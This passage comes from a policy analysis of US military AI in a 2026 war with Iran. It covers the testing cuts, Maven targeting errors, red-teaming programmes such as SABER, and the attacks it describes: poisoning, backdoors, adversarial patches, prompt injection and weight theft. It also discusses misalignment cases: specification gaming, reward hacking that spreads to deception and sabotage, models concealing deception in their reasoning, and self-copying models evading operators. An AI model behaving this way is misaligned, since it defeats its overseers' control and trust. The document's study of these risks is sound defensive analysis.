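In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) call the removal of old barriers overdue and necessary, but they worry that the Pentagon lacks the evaluation capacity to match its longer list of suppliers. The old approach of testing a system once and then using it for years doesn't suit models that do many tasks and change constantly. On a 2025 benchmark they cite, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the spread is a reason to test each use separately.

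Kane and Chaudhry also argue that the deadline defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the showcase projects and has not commented on their status. NSPM-11 requires assurance but does not assign an office or funding to it.

### Fewer people to check the results

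The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is the main independent check on whether American weapons work. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals that included rifles jamming in Vietnam. In May 2025, nine months before the United States went to war with Iran, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, expecting to save $300 million a year. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the office lost somewhat fewer working staff than posts.

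GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined what followed. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to watch, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped a support contract. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Not all of the drop is a loss of scrutiny, because some programmes left the list when they finished testing, merged or ended.

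By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 posts. The recovery was uneven, as GAO's figures for the main areas show:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Cyber testing returned almost to its original staffing, while land warfare kept about a quarter of its posts. On a small scale, this resembles the redirection claim, since security recovered before ordinary reliability. But total staffing still fell by more than half, which looks more like abandonment.

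The office has the least oversight of the Pentagon's fastest programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the armed services might use that route to avoid legally required tests. Defense News also noted that GAO had found a risk but had not confirmed any case of a hidden fault reaching the troops.

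Outsiders now have a harder time finding such a case. By the end of July 2026, the department had taken all of the test office's unclassified annual reports off its website, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office. Congress had meanwhile passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the test office to do its duties.

Hegseth gave his reason in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This has some merit, because a soldier who has no defence against drones is also in danger, and a long test programme does not protect him while it runs. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he issued guidance in November 2026 to shorten the approval of counter-drone weapons. But acquisition risk becomes operational risk when testers miss a fault,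 because soldiers then face it in battle.

### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

AI-assisted targeting was used on a new scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets and suggests which unit should strike them. Officers approve each strike.

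American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, or about 340 a day.

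The public evidence from before the war mostly concerns speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a series of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. It gives no error rate for the exercises. Maven also had a long trial in Ukraine, which an American general called its "laboratory", according to Vision of Humanity.

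The public accuracy figures are older and less favourable. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS says the system has improved a great deal since then. During the war, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

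At this tempo, even a good system makes many mistakes. If 1 per cent of 13,000 targets were wrong, 130 strikes would hit the wrong place, and at 0.1 per cent, 13 would. Officers are supposed to catch these errors, but if a cell of 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in a day, each person would have less than half an hour per target, even working all 24 hours. Witnesses told Congress at a hearing in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

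The worst known error came on the first day, when American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab. An estimated 150 to 175 people died, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps had not been updated to show the change. Officials said at first that human error was the more likely cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to object.

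Later reporting gave AI a larger role in the strike. Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October.

Whatever the review concludes, testing the image classifier alone would not have prevented the strike. A classifier can correctly recognise a building without detecting that the record of its use is years out of date. Testers would have had to include some deliberately wrong records and check the whole chain, from the database to the officer who approves the strike. The Decoder reported that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person.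 That would be cheap and would waste fewer missiles on wrong targets.

It is also unclear which model's test results would apply. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets on the first day. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited xAI's Grok in a sworn statement with helping to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. Hegseth had announced only in January that Grok would join the department's general AI website. Both accounts may be true, since Maven can use more than one model, but trials of one model are poor evidence about another.

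Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports Stanley as saying that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that minimising mistakes is his main worry in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials as saying that the systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Such systems are reliable in the narrow sense of NSPM-11, but they had not brought victory nine months after the first strikes.

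### What the front line can test

Ukraine has gone furthest in using combat to test weapons. Before Russia's 2022 invasion, official approval for a new weapon could take years. Ukraine has since cut this to weeks for many drones. Makers send early versions to front-line units, hear what went wrong and change the design. Units also earn points for hits they can prove on video and spend them on more drones, so models that fail tend to lose buyers.

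Wartime development can produce large gains quickly. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that letting software steer a drone through the last part of its flight raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. Enemy jamming often cuts the radio link at that stage, so the software makes the drone more robust as well as more deadly. Front-line experience also leads to restraint. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting locks on to fewer than half of targets because most are camouflaged.

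Combat is much worse at revealing rare failures than common ones. A unit that flies 100 missions will soon notice a fault that occurs one time in five, but it has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing one that occurs one time in 1,000. Even common faults can be hard to explain, because a one-way drone that disappears leaves no wreck to examine. Wald faced a similar problem when he studied bullet holes in returning bombers. The holes showed where a plane could be hit and survive, so the missing planes held the more useful evidence.

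The reports also come only from the people using the weapon. A crew whose drone turns back towards its own trench will complain at once. If the software misidentifies a farmer's van as a military truck and the drone hits it, the video may show only a destroyed vehicle, and the crew may not notice the error. Front-line feedback is therefore strong evidence about common faults that hurt the user but weak evidence about harm to anyone else.

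A war over Taiwan might leave even less chance to learn during the fighting. Ukraine has had years to improve its cheap drones while fighting along a fairly stable front. In a naval war with China, the most important missiles might be used up within weeks, before anyone could send a report back to the factory. More would then depend on trials before the war.

### Whether an arms race wears down safety standards

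Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race with China is eroding safety thresholds that survived a real arms race with the Soviet Union. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power. During the Cold War, Starr proposed numerical limits on risk. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept.

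With AI, they say, the companies that build the systems now do both. They also object to using general benchmarks as evidence. Aviation regulators certify each aircraft design against specific requirements and would not approve one based on a general test of all vehicles. Likewise, a commander can learn little from a model's high score on general reasoning tests about how often it will pick the wrong building. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf works, goes further and sees a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until there is evidence about its specific uses.

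A defender of faster fielding can answer that Starr's limits suit a power station, which can stay closed until it is safe. An army under attack cannot wait, so it has to compare an imperfect system with whatever it would otherwise use, such as tired human analysts, who also make fatal mistakes. By that comparison, a tool with a 5 per cent error rate is an improvement if it replaces a method with a 10 per cent error rate, even though the tool would fail any civilian standard.

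This is a good argument against a moratorium, and Khlaaf and West do not fully answer it. They reject comparisons with human performance because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. That justifies caution, since a thousand copies of a model can make the same mistake on the same day, but it doesn't settle which of two flawed methods a commander should choose. The argument is much weaker as a defence of cutting tests, because it depends on knowing the error rates of both methods. The only public comparison for Maven, from 2024, favoured the human analysts.

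Chinese military writers have expressed doubts about AI that weaken another premise of the race argument, that China would field it without such scruples. In 2024 Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. Many of the writers doubted that the systems were trustworthy enough for combat, and worried about poor data, weak testing and vulnerability to attack. Officers who write in journals do not decide what China deploys, and their leaders may overrule them. But their doubts give the Pentagon some reason to think that it could spend a few more weeks on testing without losing the race.

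## Protection against hijacking, sabotage and theft

The trial counts for proving reliability assume that chance decides which tanks a classifier sees, but an enemy can change that. Suppose a classifier misses one tank in 10,000. If enemy engineers work out which feature caused the miss, they can add it to every tank, and the classifier might then miss nearly all of them. Testers who saw no misses in 2,995 trials on ordinary tanks would probably have no warning of this.

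Finding such weaknesses takes a red team, a group the owner authorises to attack a system as an enemy would. Of all safety work, red teaming has the strongest case for growth in a war. The enemy is searching for the same flaws, and an army that overlooks one can lose its own drones, secrets or soldiers. The army therefore has reason to pay for red teaming even if it doesn't care about outsiders.

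AI companies already respond to this incentive in peacetime. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, despite being fierce competitors, were working together to stop Chinese firms from copying their models.

### What an enemy could do

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The definition appears on the page of its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which was called the AI Security Center until the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

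An attacker can make a system learn the wrong thing by poisoning its training data. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives an example in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for research bids. An intruder alters the stored data that engineers use to retrain a vehicle's vision software. The software then does badly in one kind of environment but still does well on the test range. A long war would make poisoning easier, because the enemy can stage scenes in the front-line footage that an army uses to retrain its drones.

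A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. A drone with a backdoor might find tanks reliably for years and then ignore every vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. An enemy would have good reason to save the trigger for the first day of a war, so the owner would have no earlier failures to learn from.

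Other attacks change the model's input rather than the model itself. Researchers had shown by 2014 that small alterations to a picture can change a classifier's output, and others later did the same with printed patterns on real objects. In battle, a patterned panel might hide a truck from a drone's software or make the software classify a cheap decoy as a missile launcher. Unlike ordinary camouflage, these patterns can fool software without fooling a person looking at the same picture. A human check is therefore useful, as long as the software has not discarded the picture before anyone looks at it.

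Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. A model that summarises intelligence might follow an instruction hidden in a captured file and leave an enemy brigade out of its report. An agent could do more damage, for example by sending supply lists to an outside address.

The last threat is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, put China's lag behind the United States at 7 to 10 months. Stolen weights could close a gap like that immediately. A thief can also practise the other attacks on the copy in private until they work.

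Hijacking, sabotage and theft all involve an enemy. A model can also pick up unintended goals in training without an enemy's interference, and a defence against intruders would not prevent that.

### GARD and TrojAI

American agencies were paying for this research well before the present talk of war. In 2019 DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme to develop defences against whole classes of attack. Until then, researchers had mostly blocked one attack at a time, and attackers had adapted. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

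GARD's lasting products were mostly tools for measuring the problem, including a software platform for testing defences and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. DARPA passed tools from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office in 2024. The programme had not found a general defence, and nobody has found one since.

IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started TrojAI at about the same time to detect backdoors. Its organisers gave research teams batches of trained models and asked them to identify which had backdoors. Some teams looked for statistical traces in the weights, while others searched for an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour.

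Detectors tended to do well on models similar to those they had been trained on and worse on unfamiliar ones. Some models also contained "natural" backdoors, triggers that arose by accident in training. These make sabotage harder to prove, and an enemy who finds one can use it just as effectively as a planted one.

### The SABER programme

SABER responds to the limits of this laboratory work. In most earlier studies, the attacker had the model's weights and full control over what the model saw. DARPA warns in its call for bids that such results may be misleading, because an adversarial patch in a real field has to work in glare and rain and from changing angles. The Pentagon had long-established procedures for testing deployed systems against ordinary hacking but none for attacks on the AI inside them. Bastian (2025), the Army lieutenant colonel who runs the programme, told bidders in slides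 that the Pentagon also lacked adequate tools, a suitable test site and guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

In SABER's red team, several companies devise attacks, another combines them into a toolkit, and a government team plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The government team may include staff from national laboratories and university research centres. The developers of the vehicles and drones act as the defenders.

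In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving vehicle as it crosses rough country. In the second, the team tries to make helicopter-style drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team may use physical objects, hacking, electronic interference or attacks on the model itself, but it has to act on the AI, so breaking into the steering directly does not count. Under the call for bids, the team will start without passwords or model weights, though DARPA also told bidders that it would test different levels of access.

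Bastian's slides score the red team with the formula

R = 1/(θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of creating the attack, each put on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. If a vehicle that averages 20 km/h slows to 12 km/h under attack, P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the three weights are equal, R is 2.

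DARPA wants R to rise 40 per cent above its starting level, to 2.8 in this case, by the fourth experiment of each exercise. The team could reach that target either by slowing the vehicle to about 3.4 km/h or by leaving the speed at 12 km/h and cutting its own combined time and cost nearly in half. A higher score may therefore mean quicker or cheaper attacks rather than more damaging ones. A commander should worry about both, since an enemy can repeat a quick or cheap attack many times.

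The 24-month programme starts with four months of preparation, followed by nine on the ground vehicle, nine on the drones and two to write up the lessons. DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, but the publicly known contracts came later. The tracking site BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems that month, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced its own $4 million award in May.

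These three contracts total about $12.6 million, though the figure for the whole programme is probably higher. DARPA hopes to hand SABER's methods over to bodies including the Pentagon's main weapons-testing office, whose staff Hegseth cut heavily in 2025.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. If the schedule began with the February contracts, the ground exercise would end in about February 2027 and the programme in early 2028. Results may stay unpublished even then. The exercises require a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, according to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

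The armed forces may not wait for the findings. In a question in the FAQ, one bidder assumes that the ground vehicle comes from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme on off-road driving. On 14 January 2026, DARPA declared RACER ready to pass to military units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). That was before the date of any of the three contracts. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that such vehicles need thorough red-teaming before full-scale deployment.

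SABER also leaves out generative AI, which the Pentagon now wants to deploy within 30 days of a model's release. Bastian's reason is that industry already tests language models but neglects the older kind of AI that guides drones. That division of labour is sensible for a small programme, but it leaves others to test military agents for prompt injection. DARPA told bidders it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the developers, who must fund repairs themselves.

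### NSPM-11's security orders

The administration's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, orders protection on a larger scale. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described it as partly an effort to harden systems against foreign theft and manipulation. The White House told defence, energy and intelligence officials to partner with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming, help with vetting employees, and better physical and digital security at data centres. Other orders cover basic security practices and standard test methods.

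| Order in NSPM-11 | Due in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Partnerships to protect the most advanced models | 3 October | Cooperation is under way, but there is no official list of partners |
| Joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October | No confirmed delivery |
| Standard test and evaluation methods for national security AI | 3 October | No confirmed delivery, and parts may be secret |
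| Plan for computing resources, including an AI test range | 3 September | No confirmed delivery, and the range depends on funding from Congress |

The agencies may have met their deadlines despite the lack of announcements, because they have to send the security strategy and the test methods to White House officials before publishing anything. On 20 October, NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent, but the NSA did not present them as the baseline that NSPM-11 requires. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) separately directs an interagency committee to set baseline cybersecurity requirements.

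The partnerships extend earlier work. An NSA official told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was already forming a small number of partnerships with major AI companies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August 2026 the agency had a leading role in the government's voluntary tests of new models.

The best evidence that this is more than relabelling came in December. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The administration had also asked AI companies to pause research that could help to break encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. A government that delays its own country's models in the middle of a race is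 giving up speed for security. But the reviews are secret, so outsiders cannot tell what the NSA looks for or how often it is right.

Security work is also partly protected from political disputes. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include a ban on suppliers being able to disable a military system. But it allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing threat intelligence. Breaking Defense reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and that the memo made a waiver possible.

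### Keeping the weights from being stolen

A company protects model weights partly by keeping few copies and giving few people access to them. It can also limit how fast data leaves the data centre. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief working over the network would need 200 days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive, so vetting staff matters as much as the software.

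RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to steal model weights and five levels of protection. The highest level is meant to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged that AI companies could not reach it without help from the national security agencies. NSPM-11 offers several kinds of help they had in mind. A war with China would strengthen the case for this help, since China would be the state most likely to steal the weights.

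War would also make model weights harder to protect. Every base, ship or aircraft that runs a model may hold another copy, and the enemy can recover the software from a drone that crashes in its territory. Rapid deployment therefore makes security harder even if spending on both goes up.

Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Toner (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency accused six companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).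 Guarding a data centre doesn't stop this, because the answers go out to customers. A company has to spot and block suspicious accounts.

### What happened with computer security

The US military faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when computers began to serve many users at once. Officers wanted people with different clearances to share a machine without seeing each other's secrets. In 1967 the Pentagon set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. It reported in 1970 that designers had to plan hardware, software, communications and staff procedures together. It also found that existing technology could not secure a machine open to people without clearances at unguarded terminals. The Pentagon kept the report classified until 1975.

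The Air Force then commissioned a study from the consultant James Anderson, who reported in 1972. Anderson doubted that patching holes after each break-in would make a system secure, because an attacker needs only one that remains. He proposed a "reference monitor", a component that checks every request to read or change data. It had to be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to test completely.

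The Air Force understood the threat and paid for work on a version of Multics, an advanced shared computer system, built around this idea. But it lost patience and stopped funding the project in 1976, before the redesign was finished.

In 1983 a Pentagon centre housed at the NSA published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book. Ratings ran from D, the lowest, through C and B to A1. A system rated C2 needed a separate login for each user, controls on who could open a file and a record of what people did. For an A1 rating, the maker also had to specify the design mathematically and show that it enforced the security rules. The Pentagon hoped that government purchases would persuade manufacturers to build rated systems for everyone.

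The hope came true at the lower levels. Microsoft designed Windows NT to meet C2, and logins, file permissions and audit records are now ordinary features of office computers. Only a handful of products reached A1. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a system that aimed for it, then cancelled the project in 1990, when it had few prospective buyers. Evaluations could take so long that a newer version was on sale before the old one had its rating. People who test AI models face a similar problem.

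The criteria also reflected the military's main concern, secrecy. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson pointed out that businesses worried more about fraud and errors in their records. The Orange Book offered little protection against the worm that disabled thousands of networked computers in 1988. DARPA then paid for an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of the stricter military ideas reached the public much later. In 2000 the NSA released a version of Linux with tighter access controls, and Android phones now use descendants of that code.

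This precedent supports the prediction that military demand increases security work. It also suggests that civilians gain most where their needs match the military's, and that the gains can take decades. The sponsors had those decades because the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers. A government fighting over Taiwan would probably fund quick repairs before a new design.

Anderson's idea is still useful for AI, although a neural network with hundreds of billions of weights is far too large to test completely and so cannot serve as its own monitor. Engineers can instead put a small, separate program around it that approves each action. Such a program could stop an agent from sending files to an outside address, whatever hidden instructions the agent had read, but it could not detect that a recommended target was a decoy.

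### Why commanders might still neglect security

DARPA states on its *SABER* page that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings. A commander who loses drones to jamming every day may reasonably spend money on countering jamming first. But doubt about these attacks could persist even after they begin, because an operator whose drone flies past a hidden truck cannot know that anyone fooled it.

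This doubt could reverse the result of the allocation model, in which security had a military payoff of 8 and gained budget share in war. If commanders thought the attacks had only a one in ten chance of working outside a laboratory, and so cut the payoff to 0.8, security's share would fall from about 18 per cent in peace to 11 per cent in war. The case for growth depends on commanders believing in the threat, so SABER's demonstrations are useful for persuading them as well as for finding flaws. A successful enemy attack would persuade them faster but do much more harm.

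Some of the growth might also go to offence. DARPA told bidders that ways of attacking an enemy's AI-guided drones were "certainly within scope" for SABER, and the techniques are much the same as those used to test American systems. Funding better attack tools makes American systems safer only if someone uses the tools to find flaws in those systems and then fixes them.

Even excellent security doesn't stop a system's owner from using it to do harm. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a system for unlawfully tracking protesters could have all three. Other passages in the memo, which EPIC dismissed as lip service, forbid unlawful surveillance, but keeping intruders out doesn't enforce that rule. The secrecy that protects a system from spies can also hide its misuse from auditors and journalists.

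## Alignment research: what commanders want and what they may neglect

An AI model can learn to pursue the wrong goal in training, even if no spy or saboteur has touched it. Alignment researchers try to prevent this. In the allocation model, war cut their share of the safety budget, partly because their work had only a modest military payoff in the example. In a harsher version of the redirection claim, that payoff would be zero. Whether zero is right depends on what the researchers are trying to achieve.

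### Obedience, lawfulness and control of future systems

An obedient system does what its operator intends. If a commander tells a supply agent to shorten delivery times, an obedient agent finds faster routes, while a misaligned one might record deliveries before the trucks arrive. Obedience directly benefits the army, which can give an obedient agent longer jobs with less supervision.

Lawfulness means a system stays within law and ethics even when its operator does not. An officer might ask a targeting system for a strike plan that includes a working hospital. A lawful system would leave the hospital out and note the omission. The army as an institution benefits, because unlawful killings drive away allies and informants and can put its officers on trial. But the officer who asked for the plan sees only an obstacle, so demand for lawfulness has to come from superiors, military lawyers or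 Congress.

Control of future systems means keeping people in charge of AI far more capable than today's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement in which founders and chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warned of a "real risk" that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* argues that the United States cannot truly win an AI arms race until it can make its AI loyally pursue American goals. That is a military benefit, potentially an enormous one, but it does little for a commander planning next month's operations, and an enemy would share much of it.

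The table splits alignment's payoffs in that model (3 military, 8 public) among the three aims. It again uses invented numbers, and it assumes a safety budget of $100 million in both peace and war.

| Aim | Military payoff | Public payoff | Funding in peace | Funding in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 2 | 2 | $10.1 million | $10.4 million |
| Lawfulness | 0.5 | 3 | $12.6 million | $5.2 million |
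| Control of future systems | 0.5 | 3 | $12.6 million | $5.2 million |

War leaves funding for obedience research almost unchanged, and the cuts are to the other two aims. A budget with a single line for "alignment" would not show this difference.

### How misalignment differs from unreliability

CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (March 2026) makes the most detailed case that armies should want alignment research. It starts with the Patriot failure at Dhahran, which engineers could trace to a software error and correct. A neural network has no single line of code to correct, because its behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

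Unlike unreliability, misalignment can do more harm as a system improves. A targeting system that has learned to pursue the wrong targets will find more of them as its vision gets better. Testing may also miss the fault, because a system with the wrong goal may still behave correctly under test conditions. The errors also tend to compound. An unreliable logistics program wastes some fuel, but a misaligned one can keep pushing in the same wrong direction and resist attempts to correct it.

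CNAS describes two ways this happens. One is specification gaming, in which a system earns its reward without doing the job. Researchers trained a robot arm to grasp objects by having people watch through a camera and approve good attempts. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that fits the training examples equally well. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. A military planning system could fail in the same way if its training exercises always rewarded tactical success and never included a case where winning a skirmish started a larger war.

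Recent training methods make specification gaming a greater concern. Since late 2024, AI companies have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks such as passing software tests. It also rewards any shortcut the grader misses. According to CNAS, models that learn to cheat in one setting can become more prone to deception and sabotage in others.

Some remedies are counterintuitive. Researchers found that telling a model during training that such shortcuts were acceptable stopped the cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour, apparently because the model did not learn to see itself as breaking rules. A model punished for writing about deception in its reasoning may stop writing about it but continue to deceive. A procurement office that rejected every model with an alarming passage in its reasoning could therefore end up buying models that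 are better at hiding their deception.

### Why war might bring misalignment out

War puts AI systems in situations their training never covered, and the enemy works to create more of them. If a system has learned the wrong goal but behaved correctly in every exercise, the error is likely to show in combat. CNAS also raises the possibility that models could imitate fiction, which includes many stories about military computers that turn on their owners. There is some evidence that such stories affect how models behave.

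Civilian alignment also fits armies poorly. AI companies have often trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but soldiers keep secrets from colleagues without clearances, deceive the enemy and use force. A military model must do these things when authorized, and never otherwise. A model that learns to mislead an enemy radar operator must not mislead its own headquarters about how the operation went. Removing restrictions is not enough to solve this problem, so the military has its own reason to fund research.

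CNAS's central prediction is that trust will replace ability as the main limit on military AI. An agent that plans cyber operations is more useful with a live internet connection, and one that plans battles is more useful if it can send orders. A commander who cannot predict what such an agent will do will keep it in a closed test environment, where it is much less useful. On this view, alignment research helps on the battlefield because it lets an army use abilities it has already bought.

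The Pentagon's recent conduct only partly supports this. Many of its staff took up commercial AI tools before anyone had shown that the tools improved their work, and American forces used such models to help choose targets in Iran. A lack of trust evidently did not limit those uses much. Trust may matter more for agents that act without an officer's approval, but a government that believes it is losing might deploy those too.

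CNAS worries most about two uses of AI, because a failure in either might be irreversible. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, beyond its operators' reach. A model that helps build its successors could pass on its faults, for instance by generating biased training data. Armed forces may be the first to face the danger of a model copying itself, since they are the most likely users of models with the best offensive cyber skills.

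CNAS recommends that agencies hire alignment specialists, build test sites that resemble real military networks, and buy from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. It also recommends exercises in which a red team plays a model that has turned against its operators. The team gets whatever access the model would have, such as email and code repositories, and tries to do damage without setting off an alarm. An army could run such an exercise in weeks, and if the red team succeeded, the commander would learn which weaknesses it had used.

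Congress gave some of this a legal basis in the defence authorisation act for 2026. The act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It requires the intelligence agencies to set testing standards for models before they buy them. None of these provisions requires anyone to treat misalignment and unreliability as separate problems, which is the change CNAS most wants.

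### The call for "military-grade" alignment

Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) made a more combative case in their Wall Street Journal article *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* They complained that the Pentagon was negotiating contracts worth up to $200 million each with AI companies while investing nothing comparable in making the systems steerable and secure. They wanted the government to fund neglected alignment research directly and to make suppliers devote some of their computing power to it. That research would include work on shutdown procedures a model cannot evade and goals that stay stable over long missions.

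Their boldest claim is that alignment makes AI more capable, so whoever solves it wins the race. If they are right, alignment has high military value and would need no protection in a war. Rosenblatt (2025) gave the evidence earlier that year in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. Researchers developed it as an alignment technique, and every major AI company adopted it because it also made chatbots far more useful.

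He also listed ten recent papers. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions instead of copying right ones. With only about 50,000 examples, it matched models that had used 140 times as much computing power. In another, feedback on each step of a calculation made a model better at mathematics.

These gains are real, but most come from making models more accurate or better at following instructions. They suggest that obedience has benefits, but provide little evidence about whether a model would refuse an unlawful order or accept correction once it was more intelligent than its operators. One of the ten papers is about reducing the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that alignment training can cause, which implies that such training had caused some loss.

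Rosenblatt and Berg's comparison with China is weaker. They cite an $8.2 billion Chinese investment fund and official language about "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, but the fund invests in the AI industry generally, and American official language is much the same. Both men also had a commercial interest, since they were the chief executive and a research director of AE Studio, which sells alignment research to the government.

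### Whether money followed the orders

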